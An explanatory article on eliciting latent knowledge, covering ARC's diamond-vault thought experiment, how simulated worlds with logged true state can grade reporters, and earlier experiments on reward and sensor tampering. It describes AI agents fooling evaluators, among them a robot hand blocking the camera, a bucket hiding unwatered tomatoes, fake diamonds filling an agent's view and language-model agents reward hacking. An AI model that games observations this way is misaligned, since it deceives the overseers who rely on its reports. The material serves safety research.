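# Simulated worlds with full state access as tests for eliciting latent knowledge

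## What problem would a simulated world help to study?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of how to train an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world when the people training it cannot check the answer. *Latent knowledge* here means whatever a model has inferred and uses in its predictions, whether or not its answers reveal it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works mainly on AI alignment theory, set out the problem in a December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report centres on one imagined case, a diamond in a guarded vault, and later work uses much of its vocabulary.

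Eliciting latent knowledge matters because an outcome can look good to everyone who inspects it and still be bad. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has come back to lead ARC, expects developers to train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at a task, or to appear to succeed. A person who sees only the appearance cannot tell whether the model really succeeded. In a simulated world, the experimenter can check. A gridworld (a board of cells on which simple objects move by fixed rules), a physics simulator or a game engine records where everything is, and the experimenter can read that record while showing other people only the pictures.

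### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators, which can be combined in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge from predicted footage whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, so the system can score far more plans than people could watch. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage scores best.

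People don't need to understand the plan, only its predicted result. This lets the vault use defences that no person could have designed, but it also means that the score depends on what the footage shows, not on whether the diamond is safe. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, scores as well as a plan that stops the thief. *Tampering* means any event that makes observations look normal when the state they are meant to show is not. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Alexander, 2022) gives a simple example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. In Alexander's version, people reward the AI directly whenever the diamond appears safe, and the AI drifts towards helping thieves put up photographs. It does this without ill will, because the training rewards whatever looks right on camera.

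Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, but they do not want to rely on this. It may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and it leaves people adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from their own security system. They look instead to the model that predicts the camera footage. If the camera will show a diamond only because somebody has interfered with it, a model that correctly predicts the footage at the end of a long and complicated plan has presumably taken the interference into account. The model would then already contain the information the owner most needs.

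### Training on the easy cases

To extract that fact, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the world. It could be a second output attached to the same neural network, sharing all the computation used to work out what is happening. Someone asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and the reporter answers yes or no. If the answers are honest, the owner can reject every plan that ends in tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

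The reporter has to learn from examples provided by a *labeler*, the person or program that answers questions about the world from the observations alone. In the vault, the labeler watches the footage, sees the list of actions and writes down whether the diamond is there. These labels would often be wrong for sophisticated plans, so the *baseline strategy* leaves such plans out. A weak AI operates the vault and does nothing a careful person could not follow. It may sometimes interfere with the camera, but only in ways that are obvious on the footage. The reporter trains on these easy cases, and its makers hope it will keep answering truthfully in the hard ones.

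Christiano and colleagues find the hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor must already understand the situation to predict anything, and putting that understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer questions about it. But a quite different rule fits the same examples.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues make the alternative precise by supposing that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables it is given (the first part of the video and the actions), computes the probabilities of the others' values, and uses these to predict the second part of the video. The labeler also has a Bayes net, with different variables. A real neural network would be much messier, but they argue that a training strategy that works in general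 should also work when the predictor is this tidy.

A *direct translator* is a reporter that answers according to what the predictor's internal state implies about the world. Suppose the predictor has a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while the labeler thinks in terms of a single variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and works out which of the labeler's values covers that spot. The translation is short in this example, but it could be very long if the predictor's concepts have little in common with human ones, a difference called an *ontology mismatch*. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement that accompanied the original work, describes learning to map between the two models of the world as the core difficulty.

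A *human simulator* is a reporter that answers with what the labeler would believe on seeing the observations. The name refers to simulating a person's judgement, not a world. The reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, reasons about them as the labeler would, and ignores everything else the predictor has computed.

Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *o* the footage, *a* the actions and *q* a question, and let *L*(*o*, *a*, *q*) be the labeler's answer. The human simulator computes *L*(*o*, *a*, *q*). The direct translator computes *T*(*z*, *q*), which gives the true answer whenever *z* represents the facts correctly. Training penalises any difference between the reporter's answer and *L*. On the easy cases *L* is also the true answer, so *T* and *L* agree on every example and both reporters have zero penalty. Four episodes in the vault, with an accurate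 predictor and the question "Is the diamond there?", show when the two reporters' answers differ.

| What happens | Truth | Labeler | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | No | No |
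| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect photograph over the lens | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The baseline strategy trains on cases like the top three rows, but the owner needs the answer in the bottom row. Adding more examples of the same kind does not help. Adding the bottom row with the labeler's answer makes matters worse, because the human simulator reproduces the labeler's mistake, while training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

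The same ambiguity arises without a camera. Alexander imagines training a language model to stop repeating superstitions by marking "seven years of bad luck" as the wrong answer to a question about broken mirrors. A long list of such corrections fits the rules "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what they think is true" equally well.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that the two reporters tie and that it is not obvious which one gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights) would find, so none of this shows that training will produce the human simulator. Their method is a game on paper in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other describes a possible world where it goes wrong. A single plausible counterexample defeats the strategy. This method suits people who want a guarantee, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved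 in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based strategy that looks only at behaviour can give one, even when all the feedback is correct. Which reporter an actual network learns is a separate, more empirical question.

### What counts as a clear failure

Most wrong answers in machine learning have nothing to do with this problem, so Christiano and colleagues count an answer against a training strategy only if it meets three conditions. First, the model must understand the question. It would be enough if the model could predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the words. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that it concerns something concrete and that the case is a central one. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly a robbery, but they set aside the case of replacing its atoms one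 at a time over many years, because whether that is a robbery is a philosophical question. Third, the model must know the right answer. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The last condition is the hardest to define. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have a formal definition of knowledge, but they do give signs to look for. Some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question reliably, and the model should predict better because of that feature. On the particular input, the model's output should also do well given the actual fact, and would have done worse had the reporter's answer been correct. A predictor that expects the fake screen in front of the lens to rip next week, and predicts the footage accordingly, meets this standard if its reporter still answers that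 the diamond is on the pedestal. A predictor that has only learned that the camera nearly always shows a diamond does not meet it, because it may predict the same frames correctly without having detected the theft.

The standard is deliberately narrow. If someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, Christiano and colleagues do not much mind how the model uses the word "same", but they object if it says the chair looks unchanged because nothing has happened to it, since that is false on any reading. They hope that answers to plain questions like this might be enough to keep powerful systems safe.

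### The missing answer key

Someone describing the counterexample can stipulate where the diamond is and what the predictor has worked out. An experimenter has to establish both, and in the real world even the diamond's location is hard to establish. The two reporters would give different answers only in cases where the labeler is wrong, and a labeler who knew which cases those were would correct the labels. Karnofsky (2022) argues in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that truthful answers and answers that match a human judge are the same as long as people understand everything that is going on, which is the situation in any test they are likely to run.

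Christiano and colleagues consider one partial solution, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other observers, and then labels the result from inside knowledge. This gives correct labels for some cases that would deceive an onlooker, but it covers only tricks that people can devise. A reporter could score perfectly by imitating an observer who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows.

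Work on language models faces the second difficulty, establishing what the model has worked out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a lie detector for AI requires examples that can be confidently labelled honest or deceptive, and that the field lacks them. In one trial, they told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, whereas telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answer was not a lie. Their subject is deliberate deception, and a human simulator need not be trying to deceive anyone, but a false answer is little evidence of either until someone has shown that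 the model had the true one.

A simulator removes the first difficulty because the diamond's position is stored in the computer's memory. The experimenter can log the *true state*, the complete record of the simulated world at a given moment, and compute from it a *rendered observation*, the image or sensor reading that the labeler sees. The experimenter then trains the reporter on the labeler's answers and grades it against the log, which the labeler never sees. If the reporter contradicts the labeler and matches the log, it has reported something the observation didn't show. If it agrees with a mistaken labeler, it has done what a human simulator would do.

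The log records the world and not the network, so an experimenter still has to show that ARC's other two conditions hold: that the model understood the question and that it had registered the hidden fact. A model that answers wrongly may simply be incompetent. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed experiments in which the experimenter knows all the answers but trains the model on only some kinds of question. Christiano expected these experiments to show mundane failures of generalisation well before any model learned to tell people what they want to hear. The main example was translation from French, where bilingual speakers could check the model's answers to the kinds of question left out of training. Christiano thought games such as StarCraft might make a more convincing test, because a language model has already read many honest explanations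 of French sentences and could be copying them.

The Alignment Research Center later sketched its own gridworld vault in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, with a robber, two cameras and a pressure plate under the diamond. It expected such toy problems to be relatively easy tests of ELK, because in them there is very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator.

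If that is right, success in a gridworld is hard to interpret. A reporter might expose every swapped diamond because training on easy cases generalises to honesty, or because the world was so small that translating the predictor's state was very easy. Failure is ambiguous too, since a network may copy the labeler for reasons specific to a world with a few exact rules. Simulated worlds are simpler and more regular than reality, and whether success or failure in them is evidence about reality depends on how much those two differences affect which reporter a network learns.

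## How is a vault test built in a simulator?

To build a vault test, an experimenter writes a small simulated world in which thieves sometimes take a diamond, records what a camera in that world shows, and trains a predictor and a reporter on the recordings. Most of the design work is controlling where information goes. The simulator also logs the world's true states, and only the scoring program must have access to that log. If the reporter learns from the log, even indirectly, the test no longer measures what training on a labeler's answers produces.

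### From the true state to a graded answer

The true state *s* includes the position of every object and the condition of the camera. A *transition rule* *F*, which includes the thief's behaviour, computes the next state from the current state and the vault's action *a*, so *s*′ = *F*(*s*, *a*). A *rendering function* *R* then computes the image, *o* = *R*(*s*). The simulator repeats these steps until the episode ends, saving *s*, *a* and *o* each time. Below, the same letters also stand for the records of a whole episode.

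The test depends on information that *R* discards. When a picture of the diamond covers the lens, *R* returns the same pixels whether the diamond is on its pedestal or in the thief's bag. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe such a pair of worlds, which a direct translator can distinguish but a human simulator cannot.

Christiano and colleagues specify a complete example in an appendix, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In this example, *s* is the grid, and *F* is the rule that determines which cells live or die. *R* gives only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, so the inhabitants know about objects in their world only through changes in these counts.

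A vault test usually has one fixed question, "Is the diamond there?", and if the labeler *L* also ignores the actions, its answer is *L*(*o*). Most experimenters would use a scripted labeler, such as a program that answers yes if the last frame shows a diamond and the edges of the image line up. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes labels from a program as standard practice in its field, because experiments with people are costly. However, its program computes labels from the true reward, and such a labeler would ruin a vault test because it would never be wrong. The script in a vault test may read only *o*. The experimenter can run it on every test episode and know exactly where it is wrong.

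The predictor receives only *o* and *a*, never *s*. In one training method described by Christiano and colleagues, the network uses the early frames and the actions to estimate what will happen, and encodes the estimate as a list of numbers, *z*. It makes a second estimate after receiving the later frames. Training penalises the network when the two estimates differ and when it cannot reproduce the later frames from *z*. The reporter, *r*, reads a *z* from the second estimate, so it answers questions about an episode that the network has already processed in full.

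A last function, *Y*(*s*), computes the true answer from the log, for instance by checking whether the diamond's coordinates lie on the pedestal. Training and scoring then use different standards:

- Training adjusts *r* to reduce the difference between *r*(*z*) and *L*(*o*).
- Scoring counts how often *r*(*z*) equals *Y*(*s*).

The training step must not use *Y*. Friedl and colleagues include the same restriction in their formal definition of ELK, where the training objective cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not observe.

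The predictor can detect a swap only through *o* and *a*. If two episodes match in every frame and action, no predictor can tell them apart, and a wrong answer about either is not evidence of a human simulator. A useful swap therefore leaves a trace that the labeler misses or cannot interpret, such as the motor commands that lower the picture in front of the lens. Training must also reward the predictor for tracking the diamond. If the picture falls down in some episodes, a predictor that has tracked the theft will predict an empty pedestal and so be more accurate than one that has not.

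The predictor's recordings, which need no labels, should therefore include covert swaps, while the reporter's labelled episodes should leave them out. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) divides its data this way for a vault written in Python. Its base model learns to predict all the sensor readings, including the falsified ones, but only a restricted set of examples has trusted labels.

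### Gridworlds, physics engines and game engines

Gridworlds require the fewest resources. Their state is a short list of cell contents, so an experimenter can check by hand that *Y* is right. *NAVIX* (2024) rewrites MiniGrid, a widely used collection of gridworlds, for graphics processors and similar chips, which cuts week-long experiments to 15 minutes. Gridworld images are plain coloured tiles, and the experimenter has to write most concealment as an explicit rule, such as a wall that blocks the view, a decoy with the same tile as the diamond, or a switch that makes the camera repeat an old frame.

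Physics engines compute continuous positions, speeds and collisions, so concealment can follow from ordinary mechanics. For example, a box blocks the line of sight, somebody knocks the camera sideways, or a glass replica looks right but weighs too little. Reading the state is easy, since Isaac Gym, a robot simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, returns the results of its physics calculations directly as arrays of numbers. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes its successor, which adds photorealistic images, depth maps and segmentation images, which label each pixel with the object it belongs to. The experimenter has to keep segmentation images from the labeler, because they would reveal that the fake diamond is part of a picture.

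Realistic images take longer to render. *GS-Playground* (2026) describes a split between simulators that draw simplified images very fast and simulators that trace rays of light for a photographic look. At the fast end, *A Survey* (2025), an overview of simulators for robot learning, reports that ManiSkill3's parallel rendering produces more than 30,000 frames per second on a high-end graphics processor. It also says that older programs such as PyBullet lack this kind of rendering.

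*GPUSimBench* (2026) defines throughput as the number of parallel worlds times the steps each one advances, divided by the time taken. For example, 1,000 worlds that each advance 30 steps in a second count as 30,000 frames per second. The benchmark times only the physics, so its figures are not comparable with figures that include drawing the images.

Game engines offer furnished rooms, lighting, characters and a first-person view, so they allow the most varied deceptions. A monitor can play recorded footage, a thief can wear a guard's uniform, and the theft can happen behind the viewer's back. Game engines can also be fast. *JAXenstein* (2026) reports about three times the speed of ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game *Doom*, on a single desktop computer. However, many games stop simulating whatever is far from the player, so the experimenter has to make sure that a stolen diamond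 still exists after it leaves the screen.

Both simple and elaborate simulated worlds routinely give access to their state. The program in *AtlasVA* (2026) reads exact coordinates from two grid puzzles and two three-dimensional environments. It uses them to compute rewards during training, then withholds them at evaluation, when the model gets only images. A vault test must do the reverse, keeping the coordinates hidden during training and using them for scoring.

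Generating the episodes for a modest test, say 11,000 episodes of 100 frames each, takes about 37 seconds at 30,000 frames per second. Training the networks will usually take far longer, especially if the experimenter repeats it from many random starting points to see whether the same kind of reporter appears each time.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not the result of an experiment. Suppose the reporter trains on 10,000 labelled episodes:

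- In 7,000 the diamond is safe and the camera works.
- In 2,500 a thief carries the diamond off in full view.
- In 500 a thief takes it and tries to hide the theft with a camera trick so clumsy that the labeler notices.

The labeler is right every time, so a direct translator and a human simulator both score 100%. The test then uses 1,000 new episodes. The diamond is safe in 500 of them, and in the other 500 a thief swaps it while a perfect picture of the diamond hides the swap. We assume that the predictor has registered every swap.

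| Episodes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 10,000, all with correct labels | 100% | 100% |
| Test: 500 safe | 100% | 100% |
| Test: 500 covert swaps | 100% | 0% |
| Test: all 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The overall score of 50% depends on the mix of safe episodes and covert swaps. With 900 safe episodes and 100 swaps, the same human simulator would score 90% and look fairly reliable. The experimenter should therefore report the score on covert swaps separately.

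Now suppose 100 covert swaps get into the training data. The labeler sees a diamond in each and writes "safe". The human simulator also answers "safe" for these swaps, so it matches all 10,100 labels. The direct translator answers "gone" for them and matches only 10,000 labels, or 99.0%. Training therefore favours the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues argue that if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn, training can clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The rate in the illustration is much higher, about 1 in 100. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, but this does not help against a perfect picture, because the labeller is confident and mistaken. They also suggest searching for the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour in confusing cases, then discarding them or relabelling them more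 carefully. In a simulator, the experimenter can test such remedies by adding one mislabelled swap, then ten, then a hundred, and recording when the reporter's answers change.

### When the labeler errs in the other direction

A reporter can score 100% on the covert swaps without being a direct translator. In the illustrative training data, every camera trick accompanies a theft, so a reporter could score perfectly there with the rule "answer no if the diamond is missing from the image or if anyone has interfered with the camera". If the predictor registers the interference, this reporter would also catch every covert swap, even though it detects tampering and does not track the diamond.

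To separate the two, the test needs episodes where the diamond is safe but the camera doesn't show it, for example because a cloth has fallen over the lens. A scripted labeler that answers yes only when it sees a diamond will answer no in these episodes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives general definitions of the two mistakes. It compares the true value *G* of an episode with *G*obs, the value a person expects after seeing only the observations. The *overestimation error* is *G*obs − *G* when that is positive, and the *underestimation error* is *G* − *G*obs when that is positive.

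Let a safe diamond be worth 1 and a stolen one 0. If the diamond is stolen and the picture completely fools an observer, the observer expects 1, an overestimation error of 1. If the diamond is safe but an observer sees only black cloth and gives it a 20% chance of being there, the observer expects 0.2, an underestimation error of 0.8.

Adding 500 blocked-camera episodes to the illustrative test gives 1,000 episodes in which the labeler is wrong, half in each direction. These episodes distinguish four kinds of reporter.

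| Reporter | Covert swap (truth: no) | Blocked camera (truth: yes) | Correct where the labeler is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | No | Yes | 100% |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | 0% |
| Tampering detector | No | No | 50% |
| Reporter that always answers yes | Yes | Yes | 50% |

The blocked-camera episodes must stay out of the reporter's training data because their wrong labels would penalise the direct translator, as mislabelled swaps do.

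Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, score one of their main comparisons this way, using only questions where the true answer and a deliberately flawed set of labels disagree. They measure AUROC, the probability that a random case whose true answer is yes gets a higher score than a random case whose true answer is no. On these questions, 1 means that the answers follow the truth and 0 means that they follow the flawed labels. Computing the AUROC requires both kinds of labeler error, because with covert swaps alone every true answer is no and there are no yes cases to compare.

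Roger and colleagues use the same statistic on a different selection. They keep only the cases in which every sensor reports success, and measure how often a real success gets a higher score than a faked one. A human simulator would score about 0.5, since both kinds of case look the same to the labeler, but so would a reporter that guesses at random. They also leave out some cases that would count against a tampering detector. They accept such a detector because it would remove an AI's incentive to falsify the sensors, as a detector of real success would. An experimenter who wants to know whether a reporter translates the predictor's knowledge needs to include those cases.

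Raw scores also need reference points, because some facts are hard to extract even with perfect labels. Mallen and colleagues compute the fraction of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that a method recovers: (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). The floor comes from training on the flawed labels and the ceiling from training on correct ones. Across their datasets the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a score of 0.70 would recover half of the gap. In a vault, the experimenter can get the ceiling by training a separate reporter on *Y*(*s*), used only for comparison.

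### Checking that the predictor has the answer

If the predictor never registered the covert swaps, no set of answers can distinguish a reporter that faithfully translates the predictor's state from a human simulator. The faithful reporter would answer yes after a covert swap, because everything the predictor has inferred points to a diamond on the pedestal. With the cloth over the lens, it might answer no, because in training a missing image of the diamond always meant a theft. Its answers would then match the human simulator's in every column of the table.

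The experimenter therefore trains a state probe, a small model that predicts the diamond's position from the predictor's activations. The experimenter runs the predictor on new episodes, including covert swaps, and saves its activations with the diamond's logged position, then trains the probe on half of these episodes and tests it on the other half. If the probe locates a stolen diamond but the reporter answers that it is safe, the wrong answer is not due to a lack of information in the predictor. If the probe fails, the experimenter does not count the case as a clear failure of honesty, although the activations could still contain the information in a form that the probe cannot read.

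A sufficiently capable probe could infer the theft from traces of the vault's actions, even if the predictor had not. Training the same small model on the raw frames and actions, and separately on the activations of an untrained predictor, shows how well it does without anything the predictor has learned. If the probe does better on the trained predictor's activations, this shows only that they contain the information. It is harder to establish whether the predictor uses it.

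Mallen and colleagues give an example of a successful probe. They trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on the correct answers. The probes identified the correct answers from the models' last layer almost as well when Bob was named (an AUROC of 0.862) as when the prompt called for honest answers (0.867), so the models' wrong answers did not come from missing information.

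A reporter may also fail on covert swaps simply because it generalises poorly to larger rooms or longer episodes than it saw in training. A tester can check for this by adding episodes that are equally unfamiliar but hide nothing, so that the labeler is still right. If the reporter handles unfamiliar open thefts but fails on covert swaps, its problem is specific to cases that fool the labeler. Mallen and colleagues make a similar separation. They first move from easy questions to hard ones that the model still answers truthfully, and only then to hard questions that it answers falsely.

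Finally, the experimenter has to check that the images don't give away the theft. If the picture over the lens shifts the diamond by a single pixel, a reporter could learn to spot the shift and succeed without using the predictor's knowledge of the theft. The simulator can render the same room with and without the swap, so the experimenter can find such a leak by comparing the two images.

### WorldCoder-Bench: reading the state instead of the screen

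In other fields too, an image can look right when the world behind it is wrong. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can write interactive three-dimensional worlds that run in a web browser, such as physics demonstrations and small games. It does not test honesty or train a reporter, but building it required a way to establish what is true in a simulated world, and screenshots proved inadequate. A screenshot can show a ball near a hoop, but not the ball's exact speed or whether the program has registered a collision.

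The benchmark has 2,026 tasks. Each gives the model a written description, and sometimes ready-made objects, from which it must produce a single working web page that reports its internal variables, such as positions, speeds and scores, in a fixed format. A scripted checking program called StateProbe (not a state probe in the sense used above) opens the page in an automated browser, records the variables, performs an action such as a click or key press, and records them again. It then compares the change with rules that experts wrote for that task and that the model never saw. To test the rules, the experts planted faults in working pages, such as a wrong physical constant, and revised rules or dropped tasks when a fault went unnoticed.

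Nine models attempted the 205 difficult tasks in the main test. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 27.8% on the main measure, a weighted share of the checks passed on how the world changes after an action. On varied versions of the same tasks, the best of five models scored 19.9%. GPT-5.4's pages passed 66.2% of the checks for required objects and controls, but only 26.3% of the transitions in which an action should have had a particular effect. In some pages the display updated but the underlying world did not change, much as a picture over a camera lens would show a diamond whether or not the diamond was still there.

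*WorldCoder-Bench* also compares the state checks with three outside judges on 1,434 pages. The agreement column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Judge | Agreement with state checks | Pages passed | Pages passed among those scoring below 30% on state checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that inspects page elements such as buttons | −0.02 | 32.6% | 33.7% |
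| GPT-5.4 looking at screenshots | −0.07 | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| AI agent that uses the page and reads its code | 0.11 | 49.7% | 45.6% |

The screenshot judge rejected almost every page, and the few it passed were not the better ones. The agent was far more lenient and passed nearly half of the pages that did badly on the state checks. Compared with inspecting page elements, the agent cost about 400 times as much and the state checks about twice as much.

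These figures show that checking appearance and checking internal state measure different things. They do not independently prove the state checks right, because the comparison uses those checks as its standard. The state checks also depend on variables published by the page that the model wrote, so a page can publish a false value, or run a correct world and publish its variables under the wrong names. In a sample of 596 attempts that passed none of the transition checks, wrong names or formats were the main diagnosis in 42.8%. When the testers added the missing variables for two models that had sometimes left them out entirely, the models' scores rose by only 1.9 and 1.4 percentage points, so complete omissions explain little of the shortfall.

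A vault test avoids this weakness if the simulator writes the log and the networks under test cannot change it. Keeping them separate takes some care when the simulated world contains a computer, a sensor record or a program that the AI can edit. If *Y* reads the diamond's position from a variable that the vault's actions can overwrite, the AI can tamper with that variable just as it could with a camera.

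## What have simulated worlds with corruptible sensors shown?

Since 2017, researchers have built simulated worlds in which an agent can alter the camera, the score or the log, but not a separate record of what really happened. Most use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and a training program makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to a high numerical *reward*. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. Researchers can use these worlds to measure when a policy that only makes things look good beats one that makes them good.

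### A hand in front of the camera

The best-known early case was an accident. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without access to a score. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network called a reward model learned to predict their choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

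e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂).

The agent then trained to maximise the predicted reward. Several hundred comparisons, at three to five seconds each, were enough to teach a simulated robot most of the standard tasks.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object. From that one viewpoint, this looked much like a grasp to the people judging it, so training rewarded it as it would a real grasp. Nobody had designed the task to include deception, and the robot did not need any concept of a judge to learn this behavior.

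This is an anecdote rather than a measured result, but it describes real labelers being fooled. The simulator tracked the positions of the hand and the object throughout, so a program could have checked whether they touched. In other runs, Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that compared clips by their true reward, so the comparisons did not depend on the camera angle.

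### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates apparent performance from true performance by design. Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells with two scoring rules. The agent receives the reward *R* but never sees the *performance function* *R*\*, which measures what the designer wants, including safety. *R*\* plays the same role as *Y*(*s*) in a vault test, but it grades behaviour instead of answers.

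In the tomato-watering world, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. *R* counts the tomatoes that look watered, and *R*\* counts those that are actually watered. When the agent steps into the cell that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket and neglect the tomatoes.

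One objection is that the agent cannot know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious sprinkler. Leike and colleagues accept that the task looks unfair, but reply that faulty rewards are likely in real, safety-critical uses, where people want an agent to follow the spirit of an instruction. This seems a sound defence of the benchmark. The objection is stronger for eliciting latent knowledge, because a false answer is only a clear failure if the model knew the true one. The bucket changes what the agent sees as well as its reward, and these agents had almost no memory, so under the bucket they could not tell which tomatoes had been dry.

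A predictor with a memory would do better, but its memory of each tomato would become less reliable over time. A tomato that was wet when the bucket went on is still wet after *t* steps with probability 0.97^*t*, which is about 50% after 23 steps and 22% after 50. The predictor could know that many tomatoes had probably dried out without knowing which ones, so the network would often contain no answer to elicit about a particular tomato.

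Language models have since taken the same tests. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models released in 2025 a text version of each grid and a list of available actions, with no description of the goal. The tomato world gave these averages:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
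| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The gaps are consistent with a model sometimes using the bucket, but every visible reward is far below the maximum, so none of the models stayed there. The models may not have known what they were meant to do. Çağatan and Zhao tested this possibility in another world, a boat race where an agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden performance from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that the Thinking version reached without being told. They report no such test for the tomato world.

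Good behaviour was no easier to interpret. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum for safety in a world that tests whether an agent will disable its own off-switch. But in its written reasoning, the model mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, and when the tile shut it down, it interpreted the shutdown as having picked up the object. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward in four of the worlds, not including the tomato world. Training widened the gap between visible and hidden scores in the worlds where the two differ.

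*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also puts language-model agents in five of these worlds. The agents are not told about hidden rewards and must infer what to avoid from experience and one-bit warnings of danger.

### False pictures on the lens

An agent can corrupt its reward by changing the program that computes it or by feeding that program false information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with a gridworld of rocks and diamonds. The agent is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area.

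In the version with false information, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward program uses the same view, and gives reward according to the number of diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The grid also has two special tiles, one that adds a fake diamond to the agent's view on each visit and one that adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the same positions in the view as the agent moves, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, which doesn't require moving the real diamond.

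Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write the observation as *O*(*s*; *θ*), where *θ* describes how the observation depends on the facts that matter for the task. The agent tampers when it pushes *θ* outside the range the designer intended. The words "that matter for the task" are needed because a camera with a photograph taped in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it, even though the image no longer depends on the diamonds.

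They analyse this world on paper, using diagrams of what can affect what. Such a diagram can prove that an agent has nothing to gain by influencing a variable, but it cannot prove that the agent has something to gain, so they conclude only that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper.

One of their remedies, taken from an earlier proposal by Bill Hibbard, comes very close to ELK. The designer computes the reward from the agent's *belief state* (the part of its predictive model that summarises what it has inferred so far) rather than from the observation. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its own lens knows the diamond is fake, so the trick should earn nothing. This works only if the reward program can read the belief state correctly, which requires a direct translator. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might encode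 it as (0.1, 0.9). A program written for one would reward the opposite behaviour in the other. The agent can also earn reward by getting into belief states that the program misreads.

The fifth fake is also useful because the agent can clear its view, so a predictor trained on future observations can predict them better if it retains the real diamond's location. The same is true in a vault test where the picture sometimes falls off the lens.

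### REALab: feedback made of movable blocks

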